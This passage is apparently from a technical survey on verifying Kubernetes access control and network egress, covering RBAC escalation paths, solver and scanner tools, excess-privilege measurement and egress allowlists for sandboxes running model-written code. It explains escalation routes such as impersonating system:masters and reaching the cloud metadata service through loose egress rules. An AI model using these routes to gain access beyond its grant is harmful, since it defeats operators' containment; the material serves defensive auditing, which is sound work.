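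Operators are a likely source of missing rules because they act on other people's objects with their own permissions. Käldström and Hausler give the example of a web route in one namespace that refers to a secret in another. The person who writes the route may not have permission to read the secret, but the software that serves the route has to fetch it. Some interfaces require the secret's owner to approve the reference with a ReferenceGrant object. Without such a requirement, an operator can extend a user's access to another namespace even though no binding shows it. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) studies such vulnerabilities in Kubernetes operators. To cover them, an analyst would have to learn how each operator handles the references it receives and add a rule for that behavior.

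### The group system:masters

Members of the group `system:masters` can do anything in the cluster. A default ClusterRoleBinding gives the group the `cluster-admin` role, so it would be natural to think that deleting the binding removes the access. It does not. Kubernetes warns that members bypass every RBAC check and that the API server never sends their requests to an authorization webhook. A Cedar `forbid` rule in such a webhook could not stop them. The full decision is closer to:

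Allowed(r, s) = [`system:masters` ∈ groups(r)] ∨ Authorizers(r, s)

A checker that reads only RBAC objects will usually get the group's permissions right, because the default binding happens to match them. If an administrator deletes the binding, the checker will report that the group has no access, even though its access has not changed.

A bigger problem is that the cluster's objects do not list a group's members, so the checker can determine what `system:masters` may do but not who is in it. Verifiers should state this assumption in the property ("no one outside `system:masters` can delete nodes") and check client certificates and the company's identity system separately for membership.

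Audit logs can help identify which users inherit a group's permissions, because they record the groups attached to each request. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) presents a tool that uses the logs this way. But the logs include only users who have made requests, so an emergency certificate that has sat unused for two years will not appear.

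An account can also gain privileges through impersonation. A request that impersonates a group must also impersonate a user, so the account needs the old `impersonate` verb for both. If it can impersonate at least one user, and its permission on groups isn't restricted to specific names, it can send requests as that user with the `system:masters` group added. A fixed-point calculation should therefore treat the two permissions together as equivalent to full control, even though no role mentions `system:masters`.

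`kubectl auth can-i` checks whether an identity may perform an action by querying the API server, so its answer takes account of every authorizer. `kubectl-who-can` finds everyone who may perform an action, but, as Käldström and Hausler stress, only according to RBAC. Both tools report direct permissions.

### Solver-based methods

*Formal Verification for Preventing Misconfigured Access Policies in Kubernetes Clusters* (Sissodiya, Chiquito and colleagues, 2025) translates RBAC and admission policies into first-order logic. Administrators state properties that should always hold, and an SMT solver searches for counterexamples before the policies reach the cluster. The method looks for unintended permissions, conflicts between policies, and denials that can never take effect. RBAC has no denials, so these must come from other policies.

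The researchers tested it on three cases: a container image that avoided supply-chain checks, a "shadow admin" who could gain administrator rights through RBAC, and a tenant who could cross into another tenant's namespace. Their published test environment recreates each case on Minikube, which runs a small cluster on a single computer, and uses the Z3 solver for the search. They also checked the corrected rules in each case.

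The method's most valuable part is combining RBAC with admission, because whether pod creation leads to more access often depends on both. Three chosen cases show that the method can find such errors, but not how many it would miss in an unfamiliar cluster. The method also depends on administrators to state the right properties, and it does not cover attacks on running software.

Solver-based methods can mishandle chains of permissions because first-order logic cannot by itself define "reachable in any number of steps". If the formula only states the gain rules, the solver may return one of the larger fixed points, with a circular gain that could never happen. An encoding can limit the number of steps, but it may then miss a longer chain. For RBAC, it seems better to find the least fixed point first and give the solver the result as facts, because this takes little compute.

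*Toward a Query-Driven Approach for Formal Verification of Cloud Security Configuration* (Pizzato, Bringhenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a Z3-based query language that can also combine role bindings with network rules. Its central predicate, CanAccess(u, a, o), is true if user u has a role that grants action a on object o. The paper calls this "effective authorization", but the definition covers only permissions that the user's roles grant directly. Checking this predicate alone would reveal no problem with the `notebook` account.

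Their tests measured speed and memory on artificial problems with 1,000 users, 1,000 roles, 1,000 IP addresses and 1,200 resources, using up to 40,000 queries at once. Z3 answered all 40,000 in under 15 minutes on a laptop but needed just over 30 gigabytes of memory. That capacity is plenty for most clusters, especially as administrators could split the queries into batches. The tests do not show whether the model gives the same answers as a real API server.

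### Redundant rules

In a 2023 paper in *Computers & Security*, Zahoor, Chaudhary and colleagues asked instead which authorization policies in a Kubernetes cluster are redundant. Pizzato and colleagues classify this method as event calculus, a logic for facts that change over time. For example, creating a binding could make it true that Ana may create Jobs, and deleting the binding could make it false. A fact is true at a given moment if an earlier event made it true and no event has made it false since.

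Redundancy matters most when an administrator tries to revoke someone's access. If Ana can create Jobs through her group and also through an old binding in her own name, she can still create them after she is removed from the group. A redundancy check would find the second binding in advance.

A tool that removes redundant rules has to repeat the redundancy check after every deletion. Suppose one rule lets a team get and list Jobs, a second lets it get them, and a third lets it list them. Each rule is redundant while the other two remain, but deleting all three would leave the team with no access. The tool could keep only the first rule, or only the other two. *On the Notion of Redundancy in Access Control Policies* shows that removing redundant rules one at a time can end in different policies, depending on the order.

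Redundancy analysis also misses the errors most useful to an attacker, because a dangerous permission granted only once is not redundant. The analysis should use direct permissions. In the invented cluster, `notebook` can gain everything by creating pods, so an analysis of effective permissions would mark any other grant to it as redundant. An administrator who deleted those grants would leave the permission to create pods in place.

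### Rule-based scanners

Scanners take a more practical approach and check for a list of known bad patterns. For example, rbac-police from Palo Alto Networks collects the permissions of a cluster's service accounts, pods and nodes, then evaluates them with about 20 Rego policies, each of which detects one way to misuse a permission. Users can write their own policies, scan a single namespace, or look only for accounts that are present on every node, which an attacker who takes over any node can probably use.

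An optional setting checks for admission controllers and other protections that would block some of the attacks. This produces fewer false alarms than scanning RBAC alone, but detecting one of the protections involves a trial request that some systems may log.

Unlike a general solver, a scanner needs no statement of intent, and its rules can cover dangers that a simplified logical model leaves out, such as what happens after someone takes over a node. But it finds only the problems its rules describe. If each rule covers one account, a scan would flag `gpu-operator` for its `bind` permission and `notebook` for creating pods, without reporting that creating pods as `notebook` leads to the `bind` permission. In a busy cluster, where many accounts create pods, an administrator needs to see that connection. New Kubernetes features also need new rules. For example, a library that covers only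 the verb `impersonate` will miss the newer, constrained verbs.

The two approaches work well together because a scanner's rule library is a good starting list of gain rules, which a fixed-point calculation can chain.

### When the roles themselves can change

The fixed-point calculation allows for some changes to roles, since an account can use `bind` or `escalate` to give itself more permissions. It only adds permissions, whereas a real account can also delete roles and bindings. This makes no difference for RBAC alone, because RBAC has no deny rules and no grant depends on somebody lacking another role. Deleting a role or binding therefore never increases anyone's access, and any sequence of steps that gains a permission would work equally well without the deletions.

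The calculation is therefore fast. With m identities and p distinct permissions, there are at most m × p facts to derive. Every round except the last adds at least one new fact, so the calculation takes at most m × p + 1 rounds, and real clusters should need far fewer.

This property no longer holds when a rule depends on something being absent. For example, an admission policy might permit privileged pods only in namespaces without the label `untrusted`. Someone who can edit a namespace's labels can then gain access by removing that label, but the same edit might block another way of gaining access that requires it. The checker therefore has to track combinations of labels. Twenty labels that can each be present or absent give about a million states, and each additional label doubles the number. Model checkers are well suited to this kind of problem.

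No method for checking what an identity can gain is likely to be fast in every case. For role systems with a fixed set of users and roles, where a rule can require that someone *not* hold a certain role, deciding whether a user can ever obtain a given role is PSPACE-complete. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that for systems that allow arbitrary administrative commands and new objects, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a right can ever reach someone who should not have it. Kubernetes RBAC avoids both problems because its rules are so limited, but a cluster's admission policies and operators can reintroduce them.

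*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) uses a restricted model of tenants, namespaces, roles and bindings. The model is written in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and the steps between them. Its bindings can refer only to ClusterRoles, and no group can grant more permissions than it has. The API server applies a similar check to grants, but makes exceptions for identities that hold the `bind` or `escalate` verb. A cluster that grants either verb does not meet the model's condition on granting permissions, so administrators would have to search for both verbs before relying on the model.

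### Access that exists and access that someone uses

Even a perfect calculation of effective permissions does not show whether anyone has used them. Reading a secret does not change any role or binding, so policy snapshots taken before and after a theft would be identical.

In *JANUS*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to connect permissions with behaviour. They sorted high-risk permissions into 13 families, most of which match the table of gains above, and recorded the path of bindings that granted each permission. They then carried out the permitted actions in a test cluster and trained a model to recognise each action from the system calls it produced. They used Kubernetes' audit records to confirm which action had taken place, but did not give those records to the model.

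The finished detector looks for unusual processes, files and connections, taking into account the permissions the workload seems to have used. Compared with the same detector without that information, it flagged about 14% fewer harmless items and found roughly as many malicious ones. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.37. Detection is difficult partly because requests to the API server are encrypted, so a routine query and the theft of a secret can look much the same from the node.

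## Measuring excess privilege and reducing it

An account has excess privilege if it holds permissions that its work does not require. The `gpu-operator` account in the invented cluster could bind every ClusterRole, although it only had to bind the few that it installs. If G(i) is the set of permissions granted to identity i, and N(i) is the set it needs, its excess privilege is:

E(i) = G(i) \ N(i)

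The backslash means everything in the first set that is not in the second. Tools can compute G from the roles and bindings, but they have to estimate N because no Kubernetes object records it. They usually base the estimate on what a program has done or what its code could do.

Let U(i) be the permissions that audit logs show i using, and C(i) the permissions its code could use on some path. Ideally, U(i) ⊆ N(i) ⊆ C(i), which puts bounds on the excess:

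G(i) \ C(i) ⊆ E(i) ⊆ G(i) \ U(i)

Logs cover only what happened while logging was on, so they make excess privilege look too large. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, tends to make the excess look too small, because much of a program's code never runs in a given installation. Each method can also err in the opposite direction, because logs may include an intruder's requests and static analysis may miss a call that the program assembles as it runs.

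The number of excess permissions is a poor measure of the danger, since `gpu-test` needed only one permission to gain control of the whole cluster. Administrators who remove permissions from a role should therefore compare the account's effective permissions before and after the change.

### How much excess there is

Excess privilege is easiest to identify in a few identities that exist in every cluster. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* explains that Kubernetes assigns the user `system:anonymous` and the group `system:unauthenticated` to requests that carry no authentication information. If an administrator binds a role to either one, anybody who can reach the API server gets the role's permissions. The group `system:authenticated` covers requests that pass authentication, including those from service accounts. Binding a role to that group therefore also gives the role's permissions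 to model-written code running in a sandbox that has a service account token.

In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) looked for dangerous permissions bound to these three identities in more than 65,000 clusters monitored by Datadog's researchers. Hardly any workload needs these identities to have more than the default permissions, so N is almost the same in every cluster. This makes it possible to survey that many clusters without working out what each one is for.

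The harm from such a binding depends on who can reach the API server and whether it accepts anonymous requests. Datadog Security Labs' *Unauthenticated privileged access to Kubernetes API Server* warns that API servers are often directly exposed to the internet. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, administrators can set flags that disable all bindings to the three identities except the default ones.

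Operators are harder to judge because, as *Breaking the Bulkhead* points out, they usually need substantial permissions across namespaces, so a broad role does not by itself prove excess. In *OperTraitors*, Yakim (2026) estimated N from the operators' documentation. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks threat research team where Yakim works, released a tool for these audits called OperTraitor. It reads the RBAC configuration of operators installed in a cluster or listed in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model helps compare their permissions with their documented functions, and the tool turns the difference into a risk score.

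The audit found abandoned operators in OperatorHub with overly broad permissions, and a vulnerability in IBM's Turbonomic platform (CVE-2026-6389, severity 8.8 out of 10). Yakim says developers often grant wildcards so that an operator installs smoothly. The scores help reviewers decide which roles to read first, but documentation describes features rather than API calls and may omit a permission that the operator needs for an unusual repair.

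Two other vulnerability records from 2026 concern the roles themselves:

- Red Hat's Data Science Pipelines Operator, which manages machine-learning workflows, had a ClusterRole that let it run commands in pods and manage roles across the cluster. According to CraftedSignal's *Excessive Permissions Vulnerability in Data Science Pipelines Operator* (2026), an attacker who compromised the operator's pod could become a cluster administrator.
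- The role of search-v2-operator allowed it to impersonate other identities, change RBAC objects and approve certificate requests. Averlon's *CVE-2026-70496* gives the flaw a severity of 9.9.

A fixed-point calculation would flag both roles without examining any of the operators' code, because the permissions match the gain rules in the previous section.

Earlier research found similar problems. Palo Alto Networks reviewed popular Kubernetes distributions, managed services and add-ons, and found that 62.5% of the platforms put privileged credentials on every node. In half of the platforms, one container escape was enough to take over the cluster. Unit 42 later described the mitigations that the platforms had introduced. *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) showed how attackers could use the excessive permissions of third-party applications to take control of a cluster.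 The operators in the 2026 cases pose much the same risk, because a company can tighten all its own roles and then install software that adds a broad one.

Containers can also have excess privilege on the node. Linux divides the powers of the root user into about 40 capabilities, such as `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, which allows a process to configure the network. In Kubernetes, the container runtime sets the default capabilities, so a container that requests none may still receive more than a dozen.

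*KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 open-source projects that configure containers. Of these, 112 never set capabilities, and only 29 used the recommended pattern of dropping all capabilities and adding back those required. A project counted as using the pattern if at least one of its files did, so the share of individual containers that follow it may be even lower.

### Deriving a role from audit logs

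An audit record identifies the requester, the operation, the resource and the outcome. To derive, or "mine", a role from these records, a tool can:

1. Collect an account's requests over a fixed period and discard those that the API server refused.
2. Reduce each request to its verb, API group, resource, subresource, namespace and object name.
3. Generalise the names that will not recur. A rule that covers only the pod `run-41-worker-3` is useless once that run ends.
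4. Merge the results into rules and compare them with the existing role.

Liu and colleagues describe a related system, KubeGuard, which gives language models both runtime logs and existing configuration files. It recommends network policies and workload settings as well as roles.

Generalising names restores some excess privilege, since an account that accessed three pods may now be allowed to access every pod in the namespace. But mining can also remove permissions that an account needs, because some actions are rare and others, including certain uses of `nodes/proxy`, never appear in the API server's logs.

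Suppose an account called `run-manager` supervises training jobs. In November, an administrator records its requests for 30 days and also asks a developer to check which API calls its code can make:

| Permission | Used in November | Code can use it | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get, list and watch pods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create pods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create persistent volume claims | No | Yes | Yes, to restore checkpoints after a storage failure |
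| Update nodes | No | Yes | No, the company has turned that feature off |
| Create `pods/exec` | No | No | No, somebody added it for debugging |

A persistent volume claim is a request for storage. The mined role contains only the first two rows. It works until 9 December, when the volume holding the latest checkpoints fails. `run-manager` tries to claim a new volume and restore a backup, but the API server refuses the request. The training job stays down until an engineer finds the cause and restores the permission.

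If such failures happen at random, on average once every six months, there is about an 85% chance (e^(−1/6)) that a month of logs will contain none. For a 95% chance of recording at least one, the administrator would need about 18 months of logs (6 × ln 20), and the software would probably change several times in that period.

Combining the two estimates works better. The administrator can remove `pods/exec` straight away, because there is no sign of its use in either the logs or the code. Two other permissions can be used by the code but don't appear in the logs, and someone who knows the system can decide in a few minutes whether to keep them. The team could also cause a storage failure in a test cluster and record the recovery.

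Code analysis for RBAC can be automated. Li and colleagues mention EPScan, a 2025 tool that finds excessive permissions by combining an application's RBAC configuration with analysis of its program.

### Filtering fields with an operator's own manifests

RBAC doesn't check an object's contents, so even an account whose role grants only the permissions it needs can set any field in the objects it creates or modifies. *KubeFence* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) filters the fields of API requests to try to remove this kind of excess privilege.

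They first tested whether ordinary workloads use the risky features. They took 49 Kubernetes vulnerabilities recorded between July 2016 and December 2023 and identified the source files that developers changed to fix them. They then ran 6,580 of Kubernetes' own end-to-end tests and recorded which code each one used. Only 29 tests reached vulnerable code. Most of the tests covered storage, but even without those, only 21 of the remaining 960 reached vulnerable code.

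This supports blocking unused features, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the small percentages. No test reached the code behind 46 of the 49 vulnerabilities. Real workloads may rarely use that code, or the test suite may cover it poorly.

KubeFence derives its policies from Helm charts, the packages that developers commonly use to install software on Kubernetes. A chart contains a file of default values and templates for Kubernetes objects. Some parts of the templates are fixed, others are placeholders, and some appear only if the user turns on an option. KubeFence uses charts from trusted repositories to determine which features an application requires, and restricts the application's API requests to those features.

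For example, a chart for an inference server might fix `runAsNonRoot` at `true`, leave the number of copies as a placeholder, and mount no directories from the node. A filter based on that chart could allow any number of copies but reject a pod that mounts a node directory, even though RBAC would allow both requests.

Cesarano and Natella tested KubeFence on several popular applications, using a catalogue of malicious objects based on known vulnerabilities and common misconfigurations. KubeFence blocked all of them and reduced the attack surface by an average of 35% compared with RBAC. Management operations took about 50 milliseconds longer, an increase of roughly 21%. The filter does not slow running containers.

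A chart can include an object that the application creates only in an emergency, which a month of logs may miss. But an operator may also build objects in its own code, and an administrator may make an urgent change using a field that the chart never sets. A strict filter could block either, so a team should test upgrades and repairs as well as installation.

The filter also allows any excess privilege in the chart. Parts of NVIDIA's GPU Operator must run as privileged containers, so a filter based on its chart would have to allow privileged mode, the setting an attacker would most want.

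### Deriving Linux capabilities from code

KubeCap estimates need from the program itself. Given a project's source code and configuration, it works out the capabilities for each container:

1. It fills in the project's templates to produce the final Kubernetes objects.
2. It finds the program that each container starts, looking through any startup scripts, and matches it to the source code.
3. Starting from that program's main function, it follows every call it can find until no new functions appear, and lists the system calls they make.
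4. It matches those system calls with rules about which capabilities Linux requires. Some rules depend on a call's arguments, so KubeCap tries to determine those too.
5. It subtracts the required capabilities from the original set and writes a new configuration that drops everything else.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts the rules in step 4 from sections of the Linux kernel's code. Liu and colleagues checked 97 rules that depend on arguments and found only 77 valid, so people verify the model's output before KubeCap uses it. A missing rule could remove a capability that a program needs, and an unnecessary rule would leave a program with a capability it doesn't need.

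In an evaluation on ten Go projects, KubeCap removed an average of 55% of each container's capabilities, with results ranging from 43% to 85%. The analysis took a few minutes for the largest projects and well under a minute for most of the others.

Code analysis can overestimate the capabilities a program needs because programs often choose which function to call while running, so an analyser has to consider several possibilities. Among the simpler methods compared with KubeCap, class hierarchy analysis, which includes every function that would fit the call, removed only 8% of capabilities on average. Rapid type analysis, which considers only the types of data the program creates, removed 38%. For podinfo, a small demonstration application with 14 default capabilities, the two methods kept 13 and eight respectively, while KubeCap kept four. A potentially more precise method finished on only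 three of the ten projects within an hour.

Liu and colleagues checked for breakage by deploying three of the projects with the new settings. Podinfo passed tests in three different arrangements. Minibroker, which sets up databases and similar services, completed the full cycle of creating and removing five kinds of service. Amazon's network plugin stayed healthy, and pods could still communicate. These tests followed the projects' documentation, so they could have missed a rare recovery action, just as a month of logs could.

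The Amazon plugin also shows the limits of counting capabilities. KubeCap removed one of its two listed capabilities, which counts as a 50% reduction. But the container crashed repeatedly when the researchers turned off its privileged setting, so they left it on. The change probably did little for security, because a privileged container has roughly the powers of root on the node anyway.

The largest reduction, 85%, came from an Intel device plugin that originally ran as privileged. This is the most interesting result for an AI cluster, where GPU device plugins have similar access, but the plugin was not among the projects the researchers deployed and tested. Privileged mode also gives a container access to the node's devices, which capabilities alone do not provide, so anyone using the result would first have to test it with the hardware.

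KubeCap currently supports only Go programs, so administrators would need another tool for the Python code common in AI workloads. Its analysis can also miss requirements when a program relies heavily on shell scripts or chooses its calls dynamically.

### Watching permissions that have to stay

Some dangerous permissions are necessary. `gpu-operator` needs to bind the roles it installs, so even if administrators limit it to binding those roles, an intruder who takes over its pod can bind them too. Li and colleagues' intrusion detector, JANUS, uses the list of granted permissions to help interpret what a workload does.

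As a process runs, JANUS compares windows of up to 32 of its recent system events with each of the workload's high-risk permissions and estimates whether the process is using that permission. Another model then predicts the type of the next event from the process's history and any evidence of permission use from the previous second. Events with a low predicted probability receive high scores. JANUS flags a process, file or network connection if its score is above the 85th percentile for normal activity.

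The test data contained 1,535 malicious items and 18,960 harmless ones. JANUS flagged 877 of the malicious items and 2,332 of the harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms were false. The permission information cut false alarms but barely changed the number of malicious items found. It seems to have helped mainly by accounting for normal activity that would otherwise have looked suspicious.

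Simply adding permission information to a detector may not help. Replacing JANUS's learned matching with a comparison of words, or using a simpler way to combine the two kinds of data, gave worse results than using no permission information at all. Each version was run with only one random seed, so some of the difference could be chance. The permission-matching model was also trained and tested on the same 13 families of permissions, so its performance on new families is untested.

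Li and colleagues suggest that more direct information about API requests could make JANUS's inferences more reliable. For a permission as specific as `bind`, administrators could start with an audit rule that alerts them whenever `gpu-operator` creates a binding outside a planned installation or upgrade.

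## Verifying egress allowlists: where a workload can send data

RBAC covers only requests to the API server. A pod with no permissions there can still send a model checkpoint to any address it can reach. Administrators limit those destinations with network policies, ideally written as an egress allowlist. A checker can prove that such a list blocks direct connections from a pod to the internet. But data can also leave through a service that the list permits, so the checker also has to trace connections from that service onward.

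### NetworkPolicy as a formula

Let E(p) be the set of policies that select pod p for outbound traffic, and let c be a connection's protocol and port. Pod p may open a connection to destination d if this formula is true:

Send(p, d, c) = [E(p) = ∅] ∨ ∃N ∈ E(p) ∃ρ ∈ egress(N) Match(ρ, d, c)

The first part is true if no policy selects the pod, and the second if at least one rule in one of its policies matches the connection. Inbound traffic works the same way, with I(q) for the policies that select pod q:

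Receive(q, p, c) = [I(q) = ∅] ∨ ∃N ∈ I(q) ∃ρ ∈ ingress(N) Match(ρ, p, c)

A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends:

Conn(p, q, c) = Send(p, q, c) ∧ Receive(q, p, c)

If the destination is outside the cluster, only Send matters. No NetworkPolicy can block a pod from connecting to itself or traffic between a pod and its own node.

A translator also has to get E(p) right when a policy omits the `policyTypes` field. Kubernetes then applies the policy to inbound traffic, and to outbound traffic only if the policy has an egress rule. If someone tries to block all outbound traffic with an empty egress list and forgets `policyTypes`, the policy blocks inbound traffic instead.

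The first policy that selects a pod for outbound traffic can only reduce its access, because the pod was open before. Every later one can only add access. Suppose Ana's company runs model-written code in pods in the namespace `sandboxes`. The code installs software from a package mirror, a local server that supplies copies of public packages. This policy lets the sandboxes connect to the mirror and nothing else:

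```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: mirror-only
  namespace: sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: mirror
```

The sandboxes now cannot find the mirror, because the policy also blocks DNS, the service that turns names into addresses. An engineer adds a second policy, `allow-dns`, with the same selector and this rule:

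```yaml
  egress:
  - ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
```

The rule gives a port but no destination, so it matches every destination. The sandboxes can now send UDP traffic to port 53 at any address on the internet, and `mirror-only` cannot prevent it. A solver that compares the policies before and after the change would return a counterexample, such as a sandbox sending traffic to 203.0.113.9 on that port. The engineer should add a `to` entry that selects the cluster's DNS pods.

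The first policy is fragile too. Its two selectors form a single entry, so a destination must match both. Adding a hyphen in front of `podSelector` would split them into two entries, and the policy would then allow traffic to every pod in `packages` and to any pod labelled `app: mirror` in `sandboxes`.

Red Hat lists similar mistakes from its work on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. OpenShift's DNS uses port 5353 by default, so a rule for port 53 has no useful effect. Pods that call the API server need a rule for port 6443, which Red Hat writes without a destination because a namespace selector cannot match the server's addresses. That rule is as broad as the engineer's DNS rule, and listing the servers' address range would narrow it.

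Many applications come with no network restrictions enabled. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 open-source Kubernetes applications and found that 241 had no active network policies, though some of their charts included policies that were off by default. With policies enabled in all 101 charts that defined them, 18 of those charts still left a misconfigured port open to the rest of the cluster.

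### Cluster-wide rules with priorities

A NetworkPolicy covers one namespace and cannot explicitly deny a connection. A company with 20 namespaces needs 20 copies of its default policy, and a namespace that someone forgets stays open. The ClusterNetworkPolicy object addresses both problems. Its rules can cover the whole cluster, and each has an action: Accept, Deny or Pass. Kubernetes' *API Object Overview* sorts these policies into an Admin tier, which developers cannot override, and a Baseline tier, which they can. For each end of a connection, the network plugin works through the tiers in order:

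1. It checks the Admin rules, starting with the lowest priority number. The first match decides the outcome, unless its action is Pass, which skips to the next step.
2. If any NetworkPolicy selects the pod for that direction, Send or Receive decides.
3. Otherwise, the plugin checks the Baseline rules in the same way as the Admin rules.
4. If nothing matches, it allows the connection.

Rule order now matters, so rule k decides the outcome only when it matches and no earlier rule does. If Mₖ means that rule k matches, this condition is Mₖ ∧ ¬M₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Mₖ₋₁. When two policies in one tier share a priority, the plugin may apply either first, so a sound check has to consider both orders.

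The second step is easy to mistranslate. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* says traffic moves on to the Baseline tier whenever no NetworkPolicy matches. Read literally, this means a connection from a pod with a deny-all NetworkPolicy would reach the final step, which allows it. The reference for an earlier version of the Kubernetes API states more clearly that Baseline rules apply only if no NetworkPolicy selects the pod.

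Unlike NetworkPolicy, ClusterNetworkPolicy does not deny traffic by default for the pods it selects. Google Cloud's example for restricting egress to address ranges accepts traffic to 10.0.0.0/8 and 192.168.0.0/16 but includes no Deny rule. On its own, the example restricts nothing, because all other traffic reaches the final step, which allows it. A solver asked for a permitted destination outside the two ranges would find one immediately.

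A Deny rule for 0.0.0.0/0, the range that contains every IPv4 address, can also block traffic to other pods, because their IPv4 addresses fall within that range. The Kubernetes reference suggests putting a Pass rule for pod traffic before the Deny rule. A complete list of denied ranges also needs `::/0` to block IPv6 traffic.

ClusterNetworkPolicy replaces two earlier objects, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, according to Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* (2025). Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, announced the first release with the new object on 2 June, named Calico and Kube-OVN among the plugins that support it, and expected a beta around KubeCon North America later in the year. Google added ClusterNetworkPolicy to its managed Kubernetes service in preview in August, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network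 policy to GKE preview*. The June release uses an alpha version, v1alpha2, and Kubernetes' *Versioning* warns that objects may change incompatibly or disappear before beta, so a checker should record which version it translated.

### Building a reachability matrix

A checker can evaluate these formulas for every pair of pods and store the results in a reachability matrix, with senders as rows and receivers as columns. For each policy, it compares the selectors with the pods' labels to find which pods the policy selects and which pods those may contact. It then marks the permitted receivers in each selected pod's row. If no policy selects a pod, the checker marks every receiver in that pod's row. It builds a second matrix from the inbound rules in the same way and keeps only the connections that appear in both matrices.

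In Ana's cluster, the sandboxes may connect only to the mirror, and the trainers only to the mirror and the checkpoint store. No policy selects the mirror for outbound traffic. The store may open no connections and accepts them only from trainers. Leaving DNS aside, and with an extra column for the internet, the matrix is:

| From | Sandbox | Mirror | Trainer | Store | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
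| Sandbox | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trainer | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Store | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The entry from mirror to store is 0 because the store's inbound policy rejects the connection, although the mirror's outbound side would allow it.

*Kano* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that builds such matrices quickly. A simple program checks every policy against every pod, which takes about m × n comparisons for m policies and n pods. Kano first indexes which pods have each label key, such as `role`. When a policy selects pods by several keys, Kano combines the keys' lists with a bitwise AND and compares label values only for the pods that remain. If keys are varied enough, few pods remain, and Li and colleagues put the total work at roughly m + n.

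The Kano paper reports tests on randomly generated clusters of 100 to 10,000 pods, with up to 5,000 policies. Kano's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pods, whereas the simple method's time grew with the square of that number. The paper reports that Kano built the matrix for 10,000 pods within a second, but its comparison with other tools gives 53.51 seconds for a cluster of that size. The constraint checks cannot explain the difference, because they took much less time than the matrix.

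The linear growth cannot continue forever, because the matrix has n² entries. At 500,000 pods, the matrix would take up 31.25 gigabytes. The filter also excludes no pods when a default policy selects all of them. Kubernetes selectors can match pods that lack a label, but an index that keeps only pods with the label would discard them, so a tool that supports such selectors has to handle them separately.

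Once the matrix exists, many checks are simple. A column of ones means that every other pod can reach that pod, and a one linking two users' pods may indicate a gap in tenant isolation. Kano also reports policies that others make redundant. It records which policies select or permit each pod and which pods each policy affects, so when someone edits a label, it can find the affected part of the matrix. Li and colleagues published no timings for such updates, so their results do not show how much time this saves.

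Reviewers can also use a matrix to compare two sets of policies, as Cedar's tools do for authorization rules. np-guard's *netpol-analyzer*, an open-source program, lists the connections that differ between the two sets, and a reviewer can read this list far more easily than the edited selectors. In one example, it reports that a database named `redis-cart` could previously connect to any address and now can connect to none. Red Hat's *Build-time network policy tools* includes a similar command.

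### Two attempts to model specific plugins

Clusters often use policies specific to their CNI plugin. Cilium, one of the most popular plugins, has policies that can filter by HTTP request as well as by address and port. *Cilium and VDM* (Kulik and Boudjadar, 2024) models some of these policies in VDM-SL, a specification language in which each operation has conditions that must hold before it runs.

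Kulik and Boudjadar modelled an industrial control system with two data flows. In one, an outside operator connects to a web interface on port 443. In the other, a command module sends instructions to a physical device. They ran a permitted and a forbidden version of each, and both forbidden transfers failed the model's conditions, as intended. These runs are closer to tests than to proofs, because each covers a single case they chose. The model allows one endpoint pair per policy and leaves out routing, HTTP rules and interactions between policies.

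The model also permits a transfer if either an outbound or an inbound policy allows it. Kubernetes requires both to allow it, so a version of the model for pod-to-pod traffic would permit connections that the receiver's policy blocks. For pods without policies, the model blocks traffic that Kubernetes allows by default. Neither error affects the two flows, because each has only one end inside the cluster, and that end has a policy.

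*Network Policy Verification in Kubernetes*, a June 2026 poster by Koç, Martin Navarro and Aura of Aalto University, outlines a tool for clusters that run several CNI plugins but reports no results. Each plugin may have its own policy objects and interpret unclear cases differently. The proposed matrix has workloads as rows and endpoints as columns, and marks a pair "maybe" if the tool cannot determine whether the workload can reach the endpoint. This is more accurate than a forced yes or no, and a cautious team could treat every "maybe" on an egress path as a failure.

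The poster's assumption that the configuration files list every open port is doubtful, because Kubernetes treats those lists as documentation and does not enforce them. In the 2025 study, which shares two researchers with the poster, Bufalino and colleagues found 188 cases of open ports that the files did not declare. A matrix with columns only for declared ports would omit these, even where the policies permit connections to them. A checker can avoid this by adding a column for "any other port".

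### Address ranges and cloud metadata

Destinations outside a cluster usually lack the labels that pods have, so egress rules often identify them by address range. Address ranges translate easily into logic because an IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. For example, an address is in 10.0.0.0/8 if its first eight bits represent the number 10. According to *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* (2022), Microsoft's SecGuru tool uses the Z3 solver to check network policies in Azure.

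A complete search is useful for finding pods that can reach a cloud metadata service. The large cloud providers run this service at 169.254.169.254 to give a virtual machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials for its cloud identity. A pod that can reach the service may be able to obtain its node's credentials, which RBAC does not cover.

Suppose a policy lets data loaders connect to the public internet but not the company's private network. It permits 0.0.0.0/0 except for the three standard private ranges, 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16. A solver searching for a permitted address outside the public internet could return 169.254.169.254, which is in none of the excluded ranges.

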